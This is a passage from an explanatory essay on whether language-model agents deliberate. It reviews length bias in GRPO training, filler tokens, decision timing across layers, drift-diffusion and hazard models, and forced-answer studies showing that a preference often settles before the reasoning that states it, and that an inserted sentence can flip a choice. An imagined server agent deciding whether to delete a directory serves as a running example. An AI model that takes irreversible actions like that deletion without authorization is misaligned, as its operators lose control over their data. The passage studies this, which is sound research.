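3. The method compares each response's reward $R_i$ with the rewards of the whole group to get its advantage, $A_i = (R_i - \text{mean}(R)) / \text{std}(R)$. Correct responses have a positive advantage and wrong ones a negative advantage, unless the whole group scored the same.
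4. Training makes every token in a response more likely or less likely in proportion to $A_i / L_i$, where $L_i$ is the number of tokens in the response.

The problem is the division by the response length, $L_i$. Suppose two wrong responses each have an advantage of −1. Each token gets a penalty of 0.01 in a 100-token response but only 0.001 in a 1,000-token one, so training discourages the longer response much more weakly. Among correct responses, the division favours short ones because each token gets more of the credit. Over many rounds, the model tends to write shorter responses when it is right and longer ones when it is wrong.

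Liu and colleagues found the same division in several popular open-source versions of an older algorithm, PPO, although PPO's published formula doesn't contain it. They suspect programmers carried it over from an earlier stage of training, where every block of text has the same length and the division does no harm.

Their fix, Dr. GRPO, removes the division by length, so a token in a long wrong response receives the same penalty as a token in a short one. It also removes the division by the standard deviation, which gave extra weight to very easy or very hard questions. With both changes, wrong responses stopped getting progressively longer and the model reasoned about as well as before. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) also supports the explanation, since a simplified training method produced longer outputs when it used both correct and incorrect responses than when it used correct ones alone.

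This bias would produce long failures like those Wang found, but they don't prove that it was the cause, because a model that has not found an answer would tend to keep writing even without the bias.

Developers now have several ways to avoid the problem. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends Dr. GRPO when a model's responses keep getting longer but its accuracy stays flat. Other methods deliberately include length in the reward. *RPO* (2026), for example, compares the lengths of responses within a group, and reports higher accuracy than plain GRPO on models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. But a reward for brevity also affects the length of the trace, as the old bias did. If a newer model pauses for less time before deleting a directory than an older one, its developer may simply have trained it to write less.

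Experimenters can also lengthen a trace directly, by appending the word "Wait" when the model is about to stop or by steering its activations.

### Tokens without content

If extra tokens give a model extra computation, they might help even when they contain no reasoning. Goyal and colleagues tested this by appending a run of meaningless "pause" tokens to the input and ignoring the model's output until it had processed the last one. With ten pause tokens after an input of K tokens, the model could compute K + 10 vectors per layer before choosing its next word, instead of K. They trained models with 130 million and 1 billion parameters this way. The pauses improved performance on a range of tasks when they were included throughout training.

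Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested ordinary filler such as rows of dots. Small models learned to use the dots to solve problems they couldn't solve by answering immediately, but only with suitable training. When the training data mixed dots with written reasoning tailored to each problem, the dots gave no benefit on the longer problems. On a shorter version, one model scored above 95%, but it still scored 93% with only a tenth of the dots, so it was hardly using them.

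Filler can make ordinary language models more accurate, though it was once reasonable to think it did nothing for them. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, by putting filler between a question and the place for the answer. On a task that required two linked steps to find a letter, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 61% to 70%. On a task that required adding two recalled facts, 50 tokens of counting raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6%, while 50 dots raised DeepSeek V3's only from 21.1% to 24.1%. Filler placed before the question had no effect, which makes sense because a standard model processes text from left to right and can't start on a question it hasn't reached.

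The filler test resembles the thinking steps that Taufeeque and colleagues gave the Sokoban network, since both add only computation. It shows that some of the benefit of a pause can come from computation that leaves no readable trace. An agent that wrote a row of dots or a paragraph of empty remarks before a decision might still be doing useful computation. But the gains from filler are modest and the tasks are short puzzles with one or two hidden steps, so the results don't show that a model can weigh a complicated decision while writing only filler.

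### The layer at which a prediction settles

The likely next token can become clear early or late in a forward pass. Hu, Lepori and Franke (2025), in *Signatures of human-like processing in Transformer forward passes*, looked for signs that two answers compete across a model's layers within a single pass, similar to how many people asked for the capital of Illinois think of Chicago before they remember Springfield.

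They used the logit lens, a technique that calculates next-token probabilities from the activations at earlier layers, not just the last. This gives a rough picture of what the model would say if it stopped early. At each layer $\ell$ they compared the correct answer with its rival:

$$\Delta_\ell = \log p_\ell(\text{Springfield}) - \log p_\ell(\text{Chicago}).$$

A positive value means the layer favours Springfield. Their "time to decision" is the layer from which $\Delta_\ell$ stays at or above zero until the end. A "change of mind" score measures how strongly the model favoured the wrong answer at some layer before moving away from it. The score is 2 if $\Delta_\ell$ falls to −2 in the middle layers and finishes at +1, and 0 if the model never favours Chicago.

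Researchers tested 18 language models on questions about capitals, animal categories, gender stereotypes and logical arguments. The models generally settled on the correct answer later when a tempting wrong answer was available than when it wasn't. The change-of-mind score was also higher in these cases for capitals and animals, but not for stereotypes or logical arguments. On the capitals questions, the results varied with model size. The small GPT-2 favoured the tempting answer throughout, the mid-sized OLMo-2 13B started with the tempting answer and then switched to the correct one, and the very large Llama-3.1 405B favoured the correct answer throughout.

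The study also used data on how people answered many of the same questions, including their response times, their keystrokes as they typed the name of a capital city, and the path of the mouse as they chose between "fish" and "mammal" for a whale. Measures taken across the model's layers predicted this behaviour better than its final probabilities alone. So the layers contain some information about difficulty that the output doesn't.

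This is the only one of the four measures that can detect competition between options when a model answers immediately. It does not measure a delay, because the model runs through the remaining layers whether or not its prediction has settled. The logit lens can also be inaccurate in early layers, but Hu, Lepori and Franke got similar results with a corrected version on the models that had one. They studied the first token of a short factual answer, in models not trained as assistants. For the server agent, the corresponding test would compare "delete" with "keep" at every layer just before the command. If the agent had written three paragraphs first, its preference might have changed during those paragraphs, and the last forward pass would not show the change.

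## Hesitation near a threshold, with and without deliberation

Suppose the server agent only slightly favours deleting the directory over keeping it. We might expect it to take a long time, go back and forth, and choose differently when run again. People often behave like this over close choices, and usually they are weighing the options. But slowness, wavering and inconsistency also appear in systems that weigh nothing when the choice is near a threshold, where the system favours two options almost equally and a small change would reverse the result.

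### Evidence accumulation

Roger Ratcliff's drift-diffusion model, which dates from 1978, is the most widely used account of how people make quick choices between two options. In the model, a person collects noisy evidence and chooses once the balance has moved far enough towards one option. *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling* (2026) gives a version of the equation, which in simpler notation is

$$dx = v\,dt + s\,dW.$$

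Here $x$ is the balance of evidence, which starts at zero. The drift $v$ is the average rate at which the evidence moves towards the favoured option, $s$ sets the size of the random fluctuations, and $dW$ is the random step itself. The person chooses the favoured option if $x$ reaches $+a$ and the other option if it reaches $-a$. The probability $P$ of choosing the favoured option and the mean decision time $E[T]$ are then

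$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2av/s^2}}, \qquad E[T] = \frac{a}{v}\tanh\!\left(\frac{av}{s^2}\right).$$

The formula for time follows from the one for probability. The average final position of $x$ is $aP - a(1-P)$, which simplifies to $a\tanh(av/s^2)$. Because the noise averages out and the drift covers $v$ per unit of time, the average time is this distance divided by $v$. *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* (2025) uses the same relation to infer $v/a$ from behaviour. If researchers score the two choices as +1 and −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals $v/a$.

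With $a = 2$ and $s = 1$, the model gives these results:

| Drift $v$ | Mean decision time | Favoured option wins | Of those wins, share that first went at least halfway to the other threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 99.97% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 88% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 3.95 | 60% | 33% |
| 0 | 4.0 | 50% (neither is favoured) | 33% |

When the drift is strong, the choice is quick and almost always the same. At a drift of 0.1 it takes four times as long, and a third of the runs that end at the favoured option first lean clearly the other way. Those runs look like changes of mind, but only noise caused the early lean. The slowest choices have no drift, so extra time can't improve the result. Caution helps only a little in close cases. At a drift of 0.1, moving the thresholds out to plus and minus 4 means the favoured option is chosen 69% of the time instead of 60%, but the choice takes about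 15 units of time instead of 4.

The drift diffusion model is a simple explanation of why people take longer over close choices. In *Joint modeling for learning decision-making dynamics in behavioral experiments* (2025), for example, the drift is proportional to the difference between the two options' rewards, so people take longer to decide when the rewards are similar. *Knowing When to Move* (2026) reviews the use of related models to study people's behaviour in traffic. How well the model fits choices between gambles is less clear. Hellmann and Pachur write in *When does the drift diffusion model fail in risky choice?* that this fit has had limited scrutiny, and they assembled 14 datasets with 199,157 choices to test it.

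A process like this would meet all five conditions of the working definition of deliberation if each piece of evidence came from evaluating an option against a goal. But the equation stays the same if $x$ measures only electrical static. Choices and response times can suggest that something builds up to a threshold, but not what it is.

*A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data* notes that, with a fixed drift, the time to a decision has the same distribution whichever option is chosen. The model therefore predicts that mistakes take as long as correct decisions on average, but Wang found that AI models' failed attempts at the ARC puzzles were longer than their successful ones. That result would fit the version in *Meta-Amortized Cognitive Modeling*, where the drift varies from trial to trial. Trials with a weak drift are slower and more often wrong, so mistakes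 take longer on average even though making a mistake doesn't itself slow a trial down. This seems a natural reading of Wang's result, which compared different AI models on the same puzzle, because an AI model badly suited to a puzzle would have a weak drift on it.

### Accumulation in language models

No one seems to have published a fit of the drift-diffusion model to language models that uses both their choices and the length of their reasoning. Such a fit would require many repeated runs, since a reliable one typically needs tens to hundreds of trials per condition, according to *Divide-and-Conquer* (2026).

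Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, came fairly close. In their game there are four buttons. One shows red 90% of the time and the others show red half the time. The player tries buttons for between 2 and 15 rounds and then names the one that seems biased. The researchers fitted a model in which the player adds up the evidence for each button $i$ in a memory $h_i$ and then chooses it with a probability proportional to

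$$\omega_i\, e^{\kappa h_i},$$

where $\omega_i$ is a fixed liking for that button and $\kappa$ measures how strongly the evidence drives the choice. A further setting makes early or late evidence count for more.

This separates two kinds of inconsistent player who would look alike in a log. One has seen evenly balanced evidence, so two of the $h_i$ are almost equal. The other has a small $\kappa$ and hardly uses the evidence, however clear it is. The language models that did badly had a $\kappa$ near zero, and differences in $\kappa$ alone accounted for 63% of the variation in how much the models lost by drawing poor conclusions. More reasoning usually raised $\kappa$.

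In one game that Guiomar and colleagues examined closely, the evidence shifted from button C to button A around round 11. When OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b played at high effort, its activations moved away from the region associated with choosing C and settled near the region for A from round 14. At low effort, they stayed near the region for C to the end. The activations thus changed with the evidence at high effort, but the researchers did not alter them to test whether the choice would also change. The researchers also fixed the number of rounds, so their model has no threshold and no decision time.

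Two other papers use this mathematics for different purposes. *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning* (2025) fits an equation with drift and noise to a model's internal states as it reasons. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) takes the probability that a model would answer correctly if stopped at a given step, and splits each change in that probability into an expected part, which it also calls drift, and an unexpected part that averages zero.

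Reasoning models tend to write more when a choice is close, as an accumulation model would predict. In *Humans and LLMs Diverge on Probabilistic Inferences* (2026), Gemini 3's reasoning was longer on questions where people's own answers were more spread out, with a correlation of 0.50. The correlation between reasoning length and human response times was at most 0.25 for any model. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025) cites a related finding that people answer logic problems faster when a language model's top answer has a bigger lead over the next. That paper does not claim that people and models reach their decisions by similar processes.

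*Tradeoffs between objective outcomes and human enjoyment of work* (2026) had models decide how to divide work between people and AI. All ten reasoning models it analysed used more tokens when a person's enjoyment of a task conflicted with accuracy, but nine of the ten used fewer tokens when the stakes were high. If high stakes made the models more cautious by moving the thresholds out, we would expect them to use more tokens. Perhaps high stakes made accuracy the obvious priority, so the choice was no longer close.

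Some evidence also points against gradual accumulation. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that in 3,119 reasoning traces, the largest single rise in a model's confidence in its final answer was typically 4.6 times the second largest. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) also describes an abrupt shift from an uncertain phase to a confident one. A balance of evidence that moved towards a threshold in small steps would rarely produce one dominant jump, so the drift-diffusion model may poorly describe how these models settle on an answer.

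### Balance without evaluation

Physical systems can also take a long time to settle when they start near a balance point. In *Buridan's Principle* (written in 1984), the computer scientist Leslie Lamport argued that no system can guarantee a discrete decision within a fixed time if the decision depends on a continuously varying input. The name comes from the story of a donkey that starves halfway between two piles of hay because it has no reason to prefer either.

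The argument for the donkey goes like this:

1. A tiny change in where the donkey starts makes only a tiny change in where it is one minute later.
2. If it starts at the left pile, it is still there after a minute, and the same goes for the right pile.
3. A quantity that changes continuously from one value to another passes through every value in between. So there is some starting point from which the donkey is still between the piles after a minute.
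4. The same reasoning works for an hour, or for any other length of time.

A smarter donkey would have the same problem. Telling it to toss a coin when the piles seem equally good doesn't help either, because it must first decide whether they are close enough to call for a coin, and that decision has its own borderline.

Engineers run into the problem with circuits that store a single bit. Such a circuit has two stable states, 0 and 1, with a balance point between them, much as a ball can rest for a moment on the top of a hill. If a signal arrives at just the wrong time, the circuit starts close to the balance point, a condition that engineers call metastability. A small initial imbalance $d_0$ then grows exponentially, and the time it takes to reach a readable level $D$ is

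$$t = \tau \ln\frac{D}{d_0},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant of the circuit. Each tenfold reduction in the initial imbalance adds about $2.3\tau$ to the delay. Very close to balance, electrical noise can decide which way the circuit goes. It is therefore slow and unpredictable in just the cases where a person would be, but it has no goal and evaluates nothing. Chip designers usually make the rest of the chip wait a clock cycle or two before it reads the bit, which makes an unsettled reading very unlikely but never quite impossible.

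A standard language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so it cannot get stuck on one in this way. When two tokens have nearly equal logits, the model picks one as quickly as usual, but may well pick the other next time.

### Sampling close choices

Temperature makes a visible difference mainly when the choice is close. If the logit for "delete" is 0.2 higher than the logit for "keep", the model produces "delete" 55% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 73% of the time at 0.2. With a difference of 3, the figures are 95% and more than 99.99%.

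Sampling could also produce wavering. If an agent named its favourite option in every paragraph, and each statement were a separate draw with odds of 55 to 45, about half of its consecutive statements would contradict each other. Real paragraphs aren't separate draws, but the example shows how much back-and-forth a fixed preference can produce.

Delay can arise in the same way. If an agent acts with probability $p$ at each step, it first acts on step $1/p$ on average. When $p$ is 0.2, that is the fifth step, and in about 11% of runs the agent doesn't act in the first ten steps. Someone who read the log of one of those runs could easily conclude that the agent had held back out of caution, although its chance of acting was the same at every step.

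The draw that matters may come long before the action, in a word that appears to have nothing to do with it. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, call these words forking tokens. They looked for them in answers by GPT-3.5, as follows:

1. The model writes one answer to a question, which serves as the base path.
2. At every token in that answer, the researchers list up to ten of the most probable tokens, leaving out any with a probability below 5%.
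3. They put each of these tokens in place and have the model finish the answer 30 times.
4. A second model extracts the final answers. Weighted by their probabilities, these show which outcomes were still likely at each point in the text.

This took about a million tokens per question, so the researchers tested only 30 questions from each of seven tasks. They used a statistical test to look for places where the likely outcomes changed abruptly. They found at least one abrupt change in 63% of the questions that asked the model to join up the last letters of several names, in 27% to 43% of the questions in four tasks on mathematics and general knowledge, in 7% of those on short stories, and in none of those on a simple coin-flip puzzle.

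One question required the model to identify an actress from her date of birth. At first the most likely outcome was the right answer, Robin Tunney. At the 34th token, the model wrote "Mia" where it could have written "Robin", and from there almost every continuation ended with Mia Sara. That fork is easy to understand because the token is part of a name. Other forks are less intuitive, such as one in a question about electricity use, where the most likely final answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis.

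Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance of completing an answer without drawing a token that would greatly change the likely outcomes. They counted a change as great if it was about the size of a shift from 50–50 to 92–8. The chance averaged between 13% and 33%, depending on the task. It was 20% for coin flips, even though they had found no abrupt changes in those answers. An answer can therefore look steady throughout when a different draw would have led to a different outcome. GPT-3.5 is an old model that wrote much shorter reasoning than current ones, so the exact rates may not apply to newer models.

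If the server agent deletes the directory in one run and keeps it in another, the two outputs may have first differed by something as minor as a parenthesis in the first paragraph. The reasons that follow would then differ too, and a reader would probably assume they caused the outcome. That might be partly right, because the random choice of a token could determine which reasons the model writes, and those reasons could then determine the action.

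Some randomness often remains on a shared server even after setting the temperature to zero, which should remove it. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can affect the total. If a machine keeps only three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, it gets 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. Servers keep far more digits, but they may add in a different order depending on how many other requests they are handling, so identical requests can get slightly different logits. This hardly matters when "delete" leads by 3, but it can put "delete" behind another token when the lead is a ten-thousandth. Once one token changes, the rest of the text can change too, so an agent's action near a threshold may depend on how busy the server was.

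### What waiting times can show

A single long wait could always be chance, but many waits together are more informative. Survival analysis, which statisticians use to study deaths and equipment failures, works with the hazard, which is the probability of acting at a step for runs that have not acted yet:

$$h(t) = \Pr(\text{act at step } t \mid \text{no action before } t).$$

An agent that acts with probability 0.2 at every step has a constant hazard of 0.2. If the measured hazard rises or falls, a single fixed probability can't explain the waiting times.

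*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) and *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapt the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. The language-model version has 20 steps, which stand for minutes. At each step the agent must answer either "I wait" or "I eat the marshmallow". Eating earns one point and ends the run, and waiting to the end earns two.

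The researchers varied the agent's role in the prompt. The agent could be a child, an adult, a senior or of no stated age, and it could crave marshmallows, like them, feel neutral about them or have no stated attitude. The researchers also varied whether the agent saw what other agents did, and whether it was required or only allowed to question itself before answering. The questions had no effect on the game itself.

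| | Manakina and colleagues | Bogdanov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Eight, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
| Runs | 19,200 | 84,540 |
| Ate at the first opportunity | 12.5% | 6.2% |
| Waited to the end | 75.9% | 82.4% |
| Effect of forced self-questioning on the odds of eating at a given step | × 1.42 | × 1.10 |

In both studies the hazard was highest at the start. Of the agents that got past the first step, fewer than 1% ate at each later step on average. Bogdanov and colleagues sorted the models' hazard curves into three shapes. GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low and nearly flat hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's hazard was concentrated in the first few minutes. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early peak and a second rise from about minute 14. The paper is inconsistent about Qwen3-235B, which it groups with the flat curves in one part and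 with the early peaks in another.

Forced self-questioning made the agents slightly worse at waiting. In the Gemini study, 74.1% waited to the end when they had to question themselves, compared with 77.6% when it was optional. The researchers had expected prompts with more structure, including compulsory self-questioning, to make agents wait longer. They suggest that the questions drew attention to the temptation. The questions may also have made the agents play their roles more faithfully, and an agent playing a child who craves marshmallows is arguably meant to eat. But role-playing doesn't fully explain the effect. When the researchers removed both the age and the craving, nearly every agent waited, and those that had to question themselves still did slightly worse. The effect may be specific to a few models. The average across eight models includes Gemini, where the effect was large,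 so it was probably very small in most of the others.

The two studies are also probably not fully independent. Both report exactly 15 invalid runs and almost the same number of Gemini runs that ended in eating, so the larger study probably includes runs from the smaller one. Their results still differ on the effect of seeing other agents, which made eating more likely in the Gemini study but had no clear effect across the eight models.

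Agents that ate early gave different explanations from agents that ate late. In the first few minutes, 42.6% of the explanations were mainly about desire. In the last few minutes, that fell to 16.0%, and 19.7% were about fatigue. Bogdanov and colleagues think it more likely that the models had learned how people write about waiting, or that fatigue is a more plausible excuse late in the game, than that the models were getting tired. Explanations that argued for both waiting and eating, which might be a sign of wavering, were rare throughout, rising from 0.8% in the early failures to 2.8% in the late ones.

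### Why a falling hazard can mislead

A hazard that peaks early and then falls to a low level can appear even when no agent changes, so the curve alone does not show that an agent has brought an impulse under control.

Suppose half of the runs act with probability 0.5 at each step, and the other half with probability 0.05. An analyst who pools them finds this:

| Step | Share of waiting runs that are the impulsive kind | Pooled hazard |
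|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.275 |
| 2 | 34% | 0.205 |
| 3 | 22% | 0.148 |
| 4 | 13% | 0.107 |
| 5 | 7% | 0.082 |

The hazard falls by more than two thirds in four steps, although each run's own probability of acting stays constant. The runs more likely to act do so early and drop out, leaving mostly runs that are less likely to act.

The marshmallow data contain mixtures of this kind. In the Gemini study, the odds of eating at a given step were 66 times higher for an agent in the role of a child than for one in the role of an adult. The children would have eaten early, leaving mostly adults in the later steps. The researchers' statistical models include terms for the agent's role and the other conditions, which helps, but the models can't correct for differences among runs that started from the same prompt, such as a forking token in the agent's first thought. Bogdanov and colleagues point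 out a similar effect elsewhere in their data. Agents that saw many others eat were more likely to eat and leave, so the average share of others that the remaining agents had seen eat could fall over time.

If each run has its own constant probability of acting, the runs most likely to act drop out first, so this sorting can make the pooled hazard fall but not rise. The late rise for Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small is therefore more informative than the early peak, because it means the chance of eating increased within at least some runs. The models could have been responding to reasons, but the prompt also counted the minutes and the conversation grew longer at every step, and either of those might have raised the chance without any weighing.

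### How to tell the explanations apart

One check is to save everything the agent has read and written up to some point and restart it from there many times. If the restarts split 60–40 between deleting and keeping the directory, nothing in the agent's situation explains why one run deleted it and another didn't. The standard error of a proportion $p$ over $n$ runs is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, so it takes about 400 runs to tell a 55% preference from an even split with reasonable confidence. Moving the saved point forward shows where the outcome becomes settled. If restarts from before the reasoning split evenly, but restarts from the end of any one trace nearly all agree, the outcome became settled while the model was writing. Repeated runs from each saved state can also reveal a mixture of runs that tend to wait and runs that tend to act quickly, which the pooled hazard doesn't show.

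Varying the temperature shows how much depends on the final draw. If the action comes down to one token with a logit lead of $\Delta$, its probability $p$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{\Delta}{T}.$$

An option chosen 55% of the time at a temperature of 1 should then be chosen 60% of the time at 0.5 and 73% at 0.2. If the results clearly differ from this curve, the choice also depends on something else, most likely earlier draws that changed the reasoning. Neither marshmallow study varied the temperature, so we can't tell how much of the variation in waiting times came from sampling.

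The most useful check for deliberation is to change the evidence in small steps. For the server agent, an experimenter could vary only when someone last opened the directory: yesterday, a month ago or three years ago. An agent with a fixed chance of deleting would delete equally often in every version. If the agent uses the date, deletions should rise from rare to nearly certain. If it also accumulates evidence, its reasoning should be longest around the point where it deletes half the time.

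However, a thermostat with a noisy sensor would pass part of this test. It would switch the heating on more often as the room got colder, with inconsistent results near its threshold, even though it only compares one reading with one number. To show weighing, the experimenter would also have to vary a second consideration, such as how hard the files are to replace. An agent that weighs both should need a longer period of disuse before it deletes files that are harder to replace.

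## Following the preferred option through the reasoning

An agent's final command shows which option it took, but not when it came to favour that option or how often its preference changed. Researchers can track these changes by stopping the agent at many points in the same reasoning trace and making it choose immediately each time.

### Forced answering

Forced answering goes like this:

1. The model reasons and answers as usual, and the researchers save the trace.
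2. They cut the trace at some point and discard everything after the cut. The part they keep is a prefix.
3. They add a marker that ends the reasoning, then a few words that call for an answer, such as "Therefore, the final answer is".
4. They read off the probability that the model gives to each possible answer. If the answers are too long for that, they let the model write one.
5. They repeat this with longer prefixes until they reach the end of the trace.

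Let $\pi_k(a)$ be the probability of option $a$ at cut $k$, and let $\hat a_k$ be the option with the highest probability there. The commitment point is the earliest cut from which the preferred option stays the same to the end:

$$k^{*} = \min\{k : \hat a_j = \hat a_k \text{ for all } j \ge k\}.$$

Suppose seven cuts in the server agent's trace give delete, delete, keep, delete, keep, keep, keep. The commitment point is the fifth cut. The definition depends only on which option is preferred, so a shift from 51–49 to 49–51 counts as much as a complete reversal. Every trace has a commitment point, even if it is only the last cut, so a preference that changed at random to the end would have one too.

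There are two other weaknesses. Nobody can identify the commitment point until the trace has ended, because "keep" might still have lost its lead after the fifth cut. Cutting in also interrupts the model while it is comparing two options, with text it did not write saying that the thinking is over. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* calls the added words a "soft intervention" because they push the model to commit when it might have gone on deliberating. A forced answer shows what the model would do if interrupted, which is not quite the same as what it has decided.

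### An agent in a grid

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* applies forced answering to an agent's moves. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b had to cross a 9×9 grid one square at a time, collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it saw the whole grid and whether it held the key, but not its earlier moves, and chose left, right, up or down. It wrote a median of 1,480 tokens of reasoning per choice. The researchers followed 1,276 decisions, cutting each reasoning trace at up to 80 places, usually 20 tokens apart.

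Over the first tenth of the reasoning, the model gave an average probability of 0.35 to the action it eventually took. Over the last quarter, the average was 0.92. The preferred action changed 6.0 times on average before the commitment point. The median commitment point was 49% of the way through the trace, so in a typical decision the model wrote about half of its reasoning after its preference had stopped changing. The chance that the preference would change between one cut and the next fell from 13.3% in the first tenth of the trace to 1.9% in the last.

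The rise was nearly identical, from 0.35 to 0.92, when the researchers looked only at cuts made before the text first mentioned any move as a candidate. They did this to check whether a forced choice only repeats a move that the text has already named.

In 753 decisions, the trace also contained an identifiable sentence stating the choice. The preference had settled before that sentence in all but one of them, with a median lead of 523 tokens. This lead is partly due to the definition used. A sentence counted as the stated choice only if no later sentence mentioned a different action, so a trace that announced "up" and then reconsidered "left" would count as undecided until later. Candidate moves also appeared in the text earlier than the 523-token lead might suggest. The first mention came at a median of 30% of the way through the trace, and only 37% of decisions settled before it.

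Some of the early settling reflects a default toward "right". In decisions where the model eventually chose "right", it gave that option a probability of 0.66 before any reasoning, compared with 0.14 for "up" and "down" in the decisions where it eventually chose them. Decisions that ended in "right" settled earliest, at a median of 39% of the way through the trace, and those that ended in "down" settled latest, at 61%.

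After the commitment point, the share of sentences describing the grid fell from 68% to 29%, while the share working on the problem rose from 25% to 45%. These figures are rough, because gpt-oss-20b sorted the sentences itself and about a quarter of those it put in either category did not belong there. Much of the working-out therefore came after the preference had settled. Like the manager's memo, it could be a justification after the fact or a check that would have changed the choice if it had revealed a wall in the way. The commitment point can't distinguish these, because it marks only that the preference did not change again. Even when the model gave its eventual action a probability above 0.9, the preference still changed at least once afterward 8.9% of the time.

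### The belief-action gap

The study takes its name from a measure of how well an action fits what the model appears to believe and want. The researchers used probes to estimate $q(s)$, the probability that the model's activations assign to each state $s$ of the game: where the agent is, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. They also estimated $g(s)$, the value the model places on being in a state, by finding the values that made its actual moves most probable. If $T(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to, the expected value of an action is

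$$Q(a) = \sum_s q(s)\, g(T(s,a)),$$

and the belief-action gap for the action taken, $a_t$, is

$$R = \max_{a} Q(a) - Q(a_t).$$

$R$ is how much expected value the model gave up by taking that action instead of the best one available, given its own apparent beliefs and values. In an example the researchers constructed, the agent goes right, which has an expected value of 2.47, instead of up, which has 3.95, so $R$ is 1.48.

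Over 3,194 decisions, $R$ averaged 0.467 for a move forced before any reasoning and 0.268 for the move the model made after reasoning. So the moves fitted the model's apparent beliefs and values better after reasoning, although the beliefs became less precise. On states that it had not seen in training, the probe identified the agent's exact square 34.8% of the time before the reasoning and 13.1% afterwards. The reasoning apparently did not improve the model's representation of its location, or at least not the part that the probe could read.

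The fall in $R$ is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers inferred the values from the model's moves, separately for moves made before and after reasoning, and then judged the moves by those values. On new states, the values fitted after reasoning predicted 45.2% of moves and those fitted before it predicted 29.2%, when guessing would give 25%. Values that predict the moves better tend to produce smaller gaps, so some of the fall may come from the better fit. The fall may still mean that reasoning made the moves follow a more consistent ranking of states, but a consistent ranking doesn't require weighing.

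Other evidence also suggests that the model had information it did not act on. In a separate grid with four rooms, the researchers used the same activations to fit one set of values to the model's own moves and another to the moves of a planner that always took the shortest route. The second set predicted the planner's moves 96.0% of the time, while the first predicted the model's moves only 45.4% of the time. A planner that follows a fixed rule is easier to predict than a model whose moves involve random sampling, so the gap makes this evidence look stronger than it is. In three cases, the model tried to walk into a wall even though, when asked separately, it correctly answered that the way was blocked.

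The researchers also tested whether the preference changed because the model had corrected a fact. In 46 decisions, they asked six questions after each sentence of reasoning: whether there was a wall on each of the four sides, whether the agent had the key, and whether the door was open. The preferred action changed 682 times. At least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases (2.1%).

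We would expect this both from deliberation in Aristotle's sense, which begins when the known facts still leave the choice open, and from noise. The questions covered only the agent's immediate surroundings, but the best move depends on the whole route to the key or the goal, so some of the changes may have come from the model working out that route. If so, it did not do this very well, since it switched from a worse move to a best one 182 times and from a best move to a worse one 161 times.

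### Editing the text and editing the activations

Following a preference shows when it changed, but not what changed it. The researchers therefore altered the reasoning and forced a choice immediately afterwards.

The transplanted reasoning always came from a decision that had ended in a different move. The researchers tried 396 such pairs, transplanting roughly the first tenth, half or nine tenths of the reasoning. At every length, the model gave the move from the transplanted reasoning an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move it had made from the original prompt. Even a tenth of a trace was enough. Since the early part of a trace mostly describes the grid, the model may have been relying on that description instead of the grid in its prompt. Explicitly telling the model to disregard the mismatched reasoning changed its choice in only 5.8% of cases.

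In another experiment they added a single sentence. It began with "Wait", claimed to have looked at the grid again, and named the model's second-favourite move as the correct one. How often the choice flipped depended on how strongly the model already favoured the move it would eventually make:

| Probability of the eventual action at the cut | Choices that flipped to the named move |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
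| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or above | 62.5% |

A neutral sentence of similar form that named no move changed the choice only 9.6% of the time, so the extra text alone does not explain the result.

This could show sensitivity to reasons, or the model may have copied the last move it read. It looks like copying, because the sentence gave no reason for the move and the grid was still in the prompt to check it against. The effect was also large. When the model gives one move a probability of 0.95, the other three share 0.05, so a flip means that one unsupported assertion multiplied the odds of the named move against the favourite by at least 19. On the other hand, the sentence was written as the model's own report of a second look, and people usually trust their own notes when they read that they have rechecked a result.

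Firm preferences are harder to change, which could result from either weighing or copying. Weighing would have this effect because one more consideration matters most when the choice is close. Copying would too if naming a move adds a fixed amount to its logit, since a large lead is harder to overcome. A better test would add a relevant statement that doesn't name a move, such as "there is a wall above the agent." A model that only copies would have no move to copy, while a model that uses reasons should become less likely to go up. The statement would have to be true in some runs and false in others, to see whether the model checks it.

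The researchers then tried to change the model's choice by editing activations at the last 12 tokens of the reasoning, where they could predict quite well how decided the model was (a correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 when predicting from length alone). Steering towards a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as steering by the same amount in a random direction. Replacing all the activations at those tokens with activations from a trace that favoured another move produced that move in 20.8% of cases.

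The text controlled the choice much more reliably than the activations did. But the prediction concerned how strongly the model preferred some move, not which move it preferred, so this may have been a poor place to intervene. The edits also left the rest of the reasoning for the model to read. The researchers conclude only that these edits did not control the action, not that the activations are causally irrelevant.

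### Sudden and gradual settling

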